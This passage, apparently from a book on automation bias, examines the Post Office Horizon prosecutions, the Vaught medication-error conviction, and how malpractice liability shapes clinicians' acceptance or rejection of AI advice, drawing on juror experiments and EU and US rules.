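None of these studies measured purchasers' unaided performance before and after years of using a system, so they provide no direct evidence of deskilling. Nor did any of them give purchasers a mix of right and wrong advice about which supplier to choose. They show much more about how purchasers reject good advice than how they accept bad advice.

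The experiments with managers and students suggest that some judgements involve little skill to lose. If years of experience do not help a manager predict which purchases will go wrong, handing that prediction to a formula should do little damage. But the merchants' knowledge of new car parts was worth money, and they had to keep it up by talking to suppliers. A merchant whose views no longer affect the order has less reason to talk to them.

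The planners at AlgoCo are probably more exposed to deskilling. They learned what a workable range looks like by moving quantities from one style to another, and the tool now does much of this for them. The accountants at AccComp found out what they had forgotten only after their software was gone, but a purchasing department could check sooner. Each month it could hide the system's forecast for a random sample of products, ask purchasers to write down their own, and compare these with later sales. It would have to estimate lost sales for any product that sold out. Otherwise a purchaser who correctly predicted demand for 30 punnets would appear to be wrong because the shop had only 20 to sell.

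## People punished for errors made through a system

A purchaser who wrongly overrides an ordering system may cost her employer profit but is unlikely to end up in court. Britain's Post Office, however, prosecuted hundreds of people over cash that may have been missing only in its accounting software. In Tennessee, a jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had taken the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and injected a patient with it.

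### How a branch balanced its accounts

Self-employed *subpostmasters* run most British post offices, often from the counter of a village shop. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Every stamp sale, pension payment and bank deposit changed Horizon's record of how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, which was a week at first and later a month, the subpostmaster counted what she had and typed in the totals. The software then did a subtraction:

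shortfall = holdings calculated by Horizon − holdings counted by the subpostmaster

Suppose a branch starts with £20,000 in cash, takes in £15,000 and pays out £12,000. Horizon calculates that the branch should have £23,000. If the subpostmaster counts £22,900, she is £100 short, perhaps because she gave a customer too much change or an assistant stole it. A mistake in Horizon's figure would produce the same shortfall, and she could not tell from the result which had happened.

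In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record £8,000 in cash that she was moving to a satellite branch. The screen did not close when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. The satellite branch then appeared to be £24,000 short, although no money was missing. Fujitsu traced 112 similar incidents, going back to 2010.

Other faults gave the branch and the Post Office different figures. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to a judgment on the software, first lists one called the receipts and payments mismatch. If a subpostmaster cancelled a certain step while closing her accounts, a discrepancy could vanish from her screen but remain in the Post Office's central records. She would think her accounts balanced while head office thought she owed money. Fujitsu's staff could also change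 a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.

### Why subpostmasters had to pay

For most of this period, the standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and for any loss their assistants caused. Read literally, it required someone to establish that money was really missing and why. The Post Office usually skipped this step and demanded the amount shown on the screen.

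The form for closing the accounts made that demand hard to resist. A subpostmaster with a shortfall could put in her own money or accept the sum as a debt. If she did neither, she could not move to the next accounting period and carry on trading. The screen had no option for disputing the figure. Until 2005 she could leave a disputed sum in a suspense account while somebody looked into it, but the Post Office then removed that facility, and she could only ring a helpline.

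Some subpostmasters who could not cover a shortfall shown by Horizon declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning. This was false accounting, so a software fault could lead an honest person to commit a crime. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double when she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office later charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on the understanding that she would repay the money and not blame Horizon.

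In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, hearing a group action by 555 subpostmasters, ruled that their contracts did not make a balance on Horizon an admission of debt. He also ruled that the older contract required the Post Office to show that a shortfall was a genuine loss for which the subpostmaster was responsible.

### How investigators and courts treated the figures

When a branch reported a large shortfall, the Post Office often sent auditors to count the cash and compare it with the amount Horizon showed should be there. Although the audit looked independent, the auditors could not confirm Horizon's amount, which was the figure in dispute.

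Courts also put too much trust in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times about his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon was working properly and that the losses must have come from mistakes by Castleton or his assistants. He ordered Castleton to pay the shortfall and legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

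In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The prosecution had argued that a system used in so many branches had to be fairly robust.

The argument from widespread use is weak even if the software nearly always works. In an invented example, 12,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, making 144,000 balances a year, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000, or about 14 a year. If another 40 subpostmasters a year have large shortfalls because they stole, then about a quarter of the people with large unexplained shortfalls are innocent, although the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to any system whose rare failures lead to the same accusation as a real theft.

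In the Horizon cases, the people who judged the users showed automation bias. Subpostmasters often suspected the software because they knew what they had sold and what was in the till. Investigators, lawyers and judges didn't know this, and many used Horizon's figure in place of evidence that anyone had taken the money. In the nursing and radiology experiments, by contrast, the software misled its users.

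Automation bias doesn't fully explain these prosecutions, though. Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about particular faults. In 2010, shortly before Misra's trial, a note on the receipts and payments mismatch warned that news of the fault could affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. People who withhold evidence of a fault know the system can be wrong, but they help to keep others relying on it too much.

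The number of convictions should also have raised doubts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. Either subpostmasters had become much more dishonest, or the new system was detecting thefts that the old one had missed, or some of the shortfalls were false. The Post Office had no independent measure of theft, so it could take the rise as proof that Horizon worked.

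### The judgment and the Act

In December 2019 the High Court (2019) found that faults in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The judge, Fraser, compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to a belief that the earth is flat. He praised only the latest version of the software. In a *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), which the public inquiry later released, advisers to the Post Office conceded that the Post Office had lost on almost every other point.

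The Court of Appeal then began to quash convictions, but this was slow because each person had to bring a case. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024 and quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed a separate Act. Parliament did not examine each case, so it may have cleared a few people who had stolen. Ministers accepted this risk so that hundreds of innocent people would not have to wait years for a hearing.

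Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* puts the number of convictions at more than 700, while the Law Gazette puts it at more than 900. The lower figure probably covers only the cases the Post Office brought itself, since the Crown Prosecution Service and others also prosecuted subpostmasters.

### What the inquiry has found, and who has received money

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry. The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, covers the human cost and compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the effect on people "disastrous". According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves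 because of what happened. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty.

The volume that should cover who was responsible has not yet been published. Williams said in July 2026 that it was some months away. Rowe reports that police have more than 50 people of interest and are concentrating on 15 suspects, 12 of whom they have interviewed under caution. Police had hoped to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

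By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Convictions account for a minority of the claims and of the money, and most of those affected were punished with debts they did not owe. According to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), £1,026 million of the £1,666 million paid by the end of July came from a scheme for people who had covered shortfalls themselves or suffered other losses without a conviction.

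Williams also wanted the government to define "full and fair" redress. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) says he recommended that claimants receive what they would have won in a civil court. In October 2026 ministers announced independent reviews for people who had accepted fixed sums and now thought them too low. They also ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

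### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in England and Wales had to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement alone. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement, and Parliament did so. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

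The Law Commission thought it would be fair to presume that computers work correctly, because a defendant could still challenge the record. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told the Law Gazette that the commission had not really understood software and had misread some of the experts it consulted. A defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but the records that would reveal one usually belong to whoever runs the system. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office controlled access to that evidence and was also the alleged victim and often the prosecutor. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, notes that no earlier challenge to Horizon overcame the presumption, and that the cost of losing deterred others. The evidence came out only after 555 people sued together.

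Removing the presumption might not have prevented Misra's conviction, however. Her jury heard from a Fujitsu engineer rather than simply assuming that Horizon worked, but it did not know about faults that could have supported her defence. Access to the system's fault records would have helped her more than a change in the burden of proof.

The main argument for keeping the presumption is that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that each device worked, since almost every criminal case now includes phone messages, bank records or camera footage. In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed reinstating the old rule. The revised version in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) partly addressed this objection. It would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required the court to be satisfied that the rest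 was reliable.

Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, relayed a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, about the rules abroad. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He pointed out that criminal justice in such countries still functioned. This is good evidence that stricter rules can work, although it doesn't show whether French or German courts would have caught Horizon's faults. Arbuthnot understood that Levitt preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Baroness Chakrabarti, who had sponsored the amendment, withdrew it in March.

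That left the presumption in place while the details were worked out. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. New procedural rules will help only if they give accused people a way to do this. Meanwhile, the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks, had reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

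### A drug cabinet in Nashville

Many of the Horizon defendants had done nothing wrong before the software reported false shortfalls in their accounts. RaDonda Vaught, by contrast, made a mistake that killed a patient, and she admitted it from the start.

On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She needed a scan but was afraid of enclosed spaces, so a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative. Vaught was helping wherever she was needed in the intensive care unit that day, and had a trainee with her. The reports of federal inspectors and the prosecutors' court filings give this sequence:

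1. At an automated drug cabinet, Vaught opened Murphey's list of medicines and typed "VE". Versed did not appear, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam.
2. She used the cabinet's override function, which gave her access to many more drugs.
3. She typed "VE" again and chose the first drug that came up. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those a person needs to breathe.
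4. According to the prosecutors, she passed at least five warnings or pop-ups.
5. Versed is a liquid, but the vial contained a powder. She read the mixing instructions on the back without noticing the name on the front. The cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent.
6. The scanning area had no barcode scanner. Elsewhere in the hospital, a nurse could scan a vial to compare it with the patient's prescription before giving the drug.
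7. Vaught gave the injection and left. Staff found Murphey unresponsive perhaps half an hour later, and she died the next day.

An override on the cabinet lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has approved the order, which can save a patient's life in an emergency. The term has a narrower meaning here than when it refers to a doctor dismissing an alert. Vaught also received no wrong advice from the cabinet. She chose the first item on the list, a slip similar to those doctors make on order forms.

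Prosecutors said Vaught had ignored one warning after another. Vaught said she had been distracted while talking to her trainee, but that overriding the cabinet was ordinary practice. She told the Tennessee Board of Nursing that the hospital had encouraged nurses to use overrides because of delays between its new record system, the pharmacy and the cabinets. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A hospital medication safety officer testified that technicians had fixed the cabinets' technical problems some weeks before Murphey's death.

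Both accounts could be true, because nurses who have learned to use overrides during a breakdown may well keep using them afterwards. If overrides were routine, Vaught's use of one is little evidence that she was careless. Their routine use is a much weaker defence of what she did next, since a nurse who obtains a drug by override still has to read the label. Alert fatigue may help explain why she missed the warnings on the screen.

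In March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Recklessness requires a person to know about a risk and disregard it, whereas criminal negligence can mean failing to notice a risk that anyone in her position should have noticed. The jury was evidently not convinced that she had knowingly taken the risk. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The nursing board had already revoked her licence.

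### What the regulators found about the hospital

The hospital dismissed Vaught within days and reached a confidential settlement with Murphey's family. It did not report the fatal error to the state, though the law required it to. Its doctors told the medical examiner about Murphey's brain bleed as the cause of death but did not mention vecuronium, so her death certificate recorded a natural death.

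The error became public only after an anonymous complaint in 2018 brought inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal health insurance scheme for older Americans. They found that the hospital had failed to protect patients from such errors, and that its policy had no instructions for monitoring patients after giving them drugs like these. The agency threatened to cut off the hospital's Medicare payments, then accepted its plan to correct the problems.

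Tennessee's health department first decided to take no action against Vaught, and reversed that decision only after the inspection and her arrest. Nobody prosecuted the hospital, although the lead investigator said at Vaught's trial that state officials had found it bore a heavy burden of responsibility.

Most of the steps on the way to Murphey's death could have gone differently if either Vaught or the hospital had acted differently.

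| Step | What Vaught could have done | What the hospital or its suppliers could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Read the full name on the screen | Require more letters, and recognise brand names |
| Overriding | Ring the pharmacy | Keep paralysing drugs off the override list |
| Preparing the drug | Read the front of the vial | Store paralysing drugs in separate sealed kits |
| Injecting | Check the vial against the order | Put a barcode scanner in the scanning area |
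| Afterwards | Stay and watch the patient | Set a clear rule for monitoring |

Vaught was responsible for reading the vial, and no fault in the cabinet prevented her from doing so. The hospital or its suppliers were responsible for the two-letter search, the missing scanner and the vague monitoring policy. A search that required five letters would have separated "VERSE" from "VECUR". Fixing these problems would have protected patients from any distracted nurse, while punishing Vaught could at best make her, or others who heard about her, more careful.

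The hospital's share of the blame doesn't necessarily reduce hers. Her failure to read a label was just as serious whether or not there was a scanner down the hall. But a court that considers only her actions leaves the hospital's actions to someone else, in this case an agency that could threaten the hospital's funding but did not decide who was guilty.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems who are blamed in this way to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that operators protect the system and its makers by taking the blame for failures over which they had only limited control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for misreading a reactor whose instruments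 gave misleading readings.

Horizon closely fits the main part of this description. Subpostmasters had no control over the software and could not see its fault records, yet they were punished for its errors. While courts blamed them, the Post Office could keep describing the system as sound.

The comparison also misses that in many Horizon cases no money had gone missing, whereas a crumple zone absorbs the force of a real crash. The software made it look as if there was a loss, and the Post Office then looked for somebody to blame. Elish's operators are also usually the last people who could have stepped in when a machine failed, but a subpostmaster had no comparable chance to prevent a fault in Fujitsu's code. And "misplaced blame" is too mild a description of prosecutions in which people withheld evidence that might have cleared the defendant.

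Vaught's case fits the idea of a crumple zone less well, because she had far more control over the outcome than a subpostmaster or an operator with a misleading gauge. She chose the drug, prepared it and injected it, and the vial in her hand was correctly labelled. The cabinet did not malfunction or conceal what it had dispensed. Calling her simply a crumple zone would imply that the cabinet had taken over a nurse's duty to read the label.

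The idea applies better to what happened after Murphey's death. Vaught lost her career and was convicted, while the hospital corrected its procedures and kept its funding, even though it had concealed the error and could have removed several of the hazards beforehand. This part of the comparison depends on how institutions divided the consequences, so it holds whether or not Vaught was at fault.

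Vaught had the most control over that one injection, but almost none over how the cabinet searched for drugs or where the hospital put its scanners. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to consider both kinds of control before deciding whom to punish. It comes from a handful of case histories, so it can't show how often people blame the wrong person, or whether they would have blamed Vaught less if the cabinet had recommended vecuronium.

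## How liability changes the use of advice

The drug cabinet RaDonda Vaught used gave no advice, so the jury did not have to decide how responsible a clinician should be for a recommendation. That question is more likely to come up in a malpractice claim, in which a patient seeks compensation for harm from careless treatment. A clinician can follow or reject a decision aid's advice, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong.

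| | Advice proves right | Advice proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | The patient usually benefits and has nothing to sue over | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician must show that accepting the advice was reasonable |
| Clinician rejects it | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician must explain why she dismissed a correct warning | The patient usually escapes harm, and probably nobody notices |

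To win a negligence claim, a patient normally has to show that the clinician fell below the *standard of care* and that this caused the harm. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. In English law, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided the court is satisfied that the practice has a logical basis (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*). A doctor can therefore follow wrong advice or reject correct advice without being negligent.

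A liability claim requires harm, so of the four outcomes, normally only accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice reach a lawyer. A doctor who rejects bad advice ten times gets no legal credit for it when she wrongly rejects good advice the next time.

The legally safest choice can also differ from the best one for the patient. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who accepts unusual advice from an AI system takes a legal risk. Suppose a system recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients that would harm six of them, while the usual dose would harm ten. If the doctor follows the system, four fewer patients come to harm, but each of the six can argue that she departed from accepted practice. If she gives the usual dose, she can tell a court that she did what her colleagues do.

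The standard of care can also change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once an AI tool is accurate and common enough, a doctor who ignores it could be negligent. Following the tool would then be her safest choice legally, even when she has good reason to doubt it.

### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the prediction that jurors would favour standard care. In March 2020, they gave each participant, all American adults, one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that her hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment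 harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They added 248 doctors from German university hospitals because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table regroups the average ratings by the treatment the doctor gave. A higher rating means less blame.

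| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 6.07 appears in print as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

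In 2020, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI supported it, whichever dose she gave, and 0.68 points more reasonable when she gave the standard dose. They thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to give the standard dose against it. This is nearly the opposite of what Price and his co-authors feared.

The effect was weaker in the later American sample, where the AI's support added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29. Opinions of AI may have changed, but the later analysis also excluded nearly half of the people recruited, compared with about a third in 2020, so the two groups may not be comparable.

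Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are legally equivalent. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their test treated any difference of less than about 0.8 of a point as equivalent. They treat the gap between Americans' ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice as important, yet it was only 0.71. The firmer result is that no group clearly penalised a doctor for accepting non-standard advice instead of rejecting it, while all three penalised her for rejecting standard advice.

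A rating isn't a verdict, though, and nearly all the averages were above the middle of the scale, so many participants may have excused the doctor in every version. They also read only one short story and heard no expert witnesses, who in a real trial would argue over whether the dose was sensible. Most claims settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers bargain with the likely verdict in mind. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a reply to the first experiment, points out that liability also influences the hospitals that install these tools and the developers who make them.

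### A missed brain bleed

The chemotherapy story was about choosing a treatment, but Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment about missed findings. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public descriptions of two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after treatment was delayed. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI system had also missed the problem or had found it.

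In the brain case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same each time. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist's defence much more than agreeing with it helped.

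Part of that penalty is reasonable. A flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and it is some evidence that the bleed was visible. But how much it should count depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If nine flags in ten are false, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them, and a jury that doesn't know the false alarm rate will think her more reckless than she was.

Bernstein's team also told some participants the system's error rates. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people who aren't told the error rates assume that AI gets everything right. Participants may also have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if a system that seldom misses one had missed it.

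Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up from March 2026 in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When she had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did.

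The 22-point difference, which hospitals may find attractive, measures how careful the radiologist appeared. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, giving their own rating first did not seem to protect radiologists much from wrong advice. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk with a second reading that takes extra time and does little to improve accuracy.

### What clinicians do about the risk

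A radiologist who sees no bleed on a flagged scan can protect herself from a lawsuit by ordering another test. Suppose she sees nothing on 100 flagged scans, but two of the patients have a bleed. If she follows up all 100, she avoids two possible lawsuits, and 98 patients have a test they did not need. This may be worthwhile for the patients too, because missing a brain bleed can be disastrous. The case for follow-up is weaker when the finding is usually harmless and the next test has its own risks. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that such follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone bears the cost.

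Some radiologists say they feel this pressure. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Scan readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said the legal implications made it hard not to follow up on what the AI had marked. They also thought the marks could lead to invasive procedures with complications.

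Worry about disagreeing with software may fade with use. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports on the introduction of software that prioritises chest X-rays in the NHS. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable doing so, because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked.

These are reports of feelings, and none of the three studies measured how many extra tests radiologists ordered as a result. If the effect is real, though, some of what looks like automation bias in hospital records is self-protection against liability.

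### Whether accountability improves judgement

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people show less automation bias when they are held accountable, again with students using a flight simulator and an imperfect automated aid. They made some students answerable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for something narrower, such as response speed. Only the students answerable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias.

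What an organisation checks therefore affects how its staff use forms and alerts. Child-protection teams in England were held to deadlines, which they met partly by skipping the pages about the child. Nurses have a reason to obey a sepsis alert quickly if their hospital checks how fast they act on it. Reviewing whether they treated the right patients would give them a reason to look at the patient.

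The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues also imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect, perhaps because the pilots already felt about as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so this doesn't show that making people answerable to a manager or a court would produce the same behaviour.

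A smaller experiment had a more positive result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more mistakes, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. But with about 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the accountable groups.

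Malpractice law holds people accountable differently from any of these experiments. Skitka's students had to answer for every decision, so following wrong advice and rejecting right advice counted equally against them. A doctor has to answer for the few decisions that end in harm, often years later, and the people judging her seem to be harsher if she disagreed with the software. She can reduce her risk of liability by thinking harder about each recommendation, but agreeing more often also reduces it and takes less time.

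### What the rules require

The main rules in the United States and the European Union place duties on hospitals and software companies but do not specify when a doctor should follow a recommendation.

A 2024 American anti-discrimination rule, made under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers health-care providers and insurers that receive federal money, including most hospitals. From May 2025, they had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their *patient care decision support tools* use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The tools include paper formulas and flowcharts as well as AI. The duty falls on organisations, which can compare a tool's results across many patients.

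The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance in January 2026 on which decision-support software it will treat as a device. By law, some software for professionals falls outside device regulation if, among other conditions, its users can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely mainly on the software. The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the previous version. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

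This approach assumes that professionals will review advice if they can, but many students in Lyell's prescribing experiment reviewed it superficially or not at all. A developer can satisfy the condition by displaying the sources for the advice, even if nobody reads them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a superior can order someone to follow an alert, as Adam Hart's charge nurse did with a sepsis alert.

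These duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from August 2026 to high-risk systems in listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, a company could comply by printing a warning about over-reliance in its manual. When Skitka's team put the word "Verify" on the display itself, it did not reduce errors.

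Britain has no equivalent Act, so English courts would apply the ordinary law of negligence. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI was named as a possible factor, according to Sánchez, who cites a September 2026 article by Sokol. These are allegations, and no court has found that AI caused the harm. To prove that it did, a patient would need to know what the software displayed and when, but someone else usually holds those records, as with Horizon.

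### Sharing the liability

One proposal is to divide responsibility between the clinician, the hospital and the developer. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Most of the doctors interviewed in India and Singapore for *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?* accepted that they were liable because they made the final decision. Others thought the hospital should take some responsibility if it made the system compulsory.

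Holm and colleagues give an example that supports the second view. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows her hospital's guideline and consults an AI system that she believes is better than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76 per cent chance of one condition, and the patient's symptoms fit it reasonably well. She treats him for that condition, but he has a rarer one that makes the treatment dangerous. She made the decision, but the hospital gave her the system, told her to trust it and left her little time to think.

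If liability is shared, the patient would have to work out whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was at fault, and each has a reason to blame the others. Sharing liability also creates a risk for later patients. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes *responsibility diffusion*, in which people feel less accountable because others share the responsibility, and may then check the AI's recommendations less carefully. Giving each party its own duty would probably work better than giving everyone a share of every error. The doctor could be responsible for checking the patient, and the hospital for monitoring how often the system is wrong.

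Patients could also sue the developer under product liability law, which requires them to prove that a defective product harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a system is defective, however. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each recognise 97 per cent of patients with a dangerous cancer. The systems will probably miss different patients, so a patient missed by one can't show that it is defective by pointing out that the other would have caught his cancer. In some legal systems, it has also been unclear whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, which settles the question there for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

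### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues prefer a fund that pays patients for unexpected harm regardless of who was to blame. They point out that negligence law could leave injured patients worse off as AI improves. If a system usually outperforms doctors, fewer patients will come to harm, but those who do will find it harder to prove negligence because following the system is usually reasonable.

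New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for all kinds of personal injury since 1974. Injured patients can't sue for damages. Instead, they claim from the scheme and have to show that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. The scheme's staff collect the evidence. Between 1992 and 2005, patients also had to show medical error. The 2005 reforms, which removed this requirement, gave more patients access to compensation but made the scheme more expensive.

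Such proposals fail most often because of objections to their cost. Another objection is that doctors and hospitals may take less care if nobody can sue them. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could recover money from developers whose systems were at fault, which would preserve some deterrent for developers. Losing the deterrent may matter less for doctors. If jurors punish doctors for disagreeing with AI, the present system partly deters them from disagreeing even when they should. A fund would pay the patient whether the doctor had followed the advice or rejected it. Employers and professional regulators would still have to deal with doctors who accepted all advice without reading it.

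A fund for AI errors alone would also be hard to defend to a patient whose doctor made the same mistake without software. Holm and colleagues accept that their proposal might eventually lead to a scheme for all medical injuries, which would be fairer but cost still more.

### Writing down the reason

Sánchez discusses a cheaper proposal, in which clinicians record why they accepted or rejected advice. A note made at the time is better evidence than a memory several years later, and it could show a jury that a radiologist had considered the software's flag and had a reason to dismiss it. A hospital could also compare the recorded reasons with patients' outcomes to learn which kinds of advice its staff misjudge.

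But the notes may reveal very little, just as the reasons doctors chose for overriding the blood-pressure alert did. Doctors who expect a lawyer to read the note have an even stronger incentive to choose a safe phrase.

The extra work could also push people towards agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels and were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A form that demands a reason only for rejecting advice would likewise make rejecting it more work than accepting it. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance, but a doctor who sees dozens of recommendations a day would soon paste in the same sentence each time. It would be more realistic to ask for a reason only when a decision could do serious harm, whether she accepts or rejects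 the advice.

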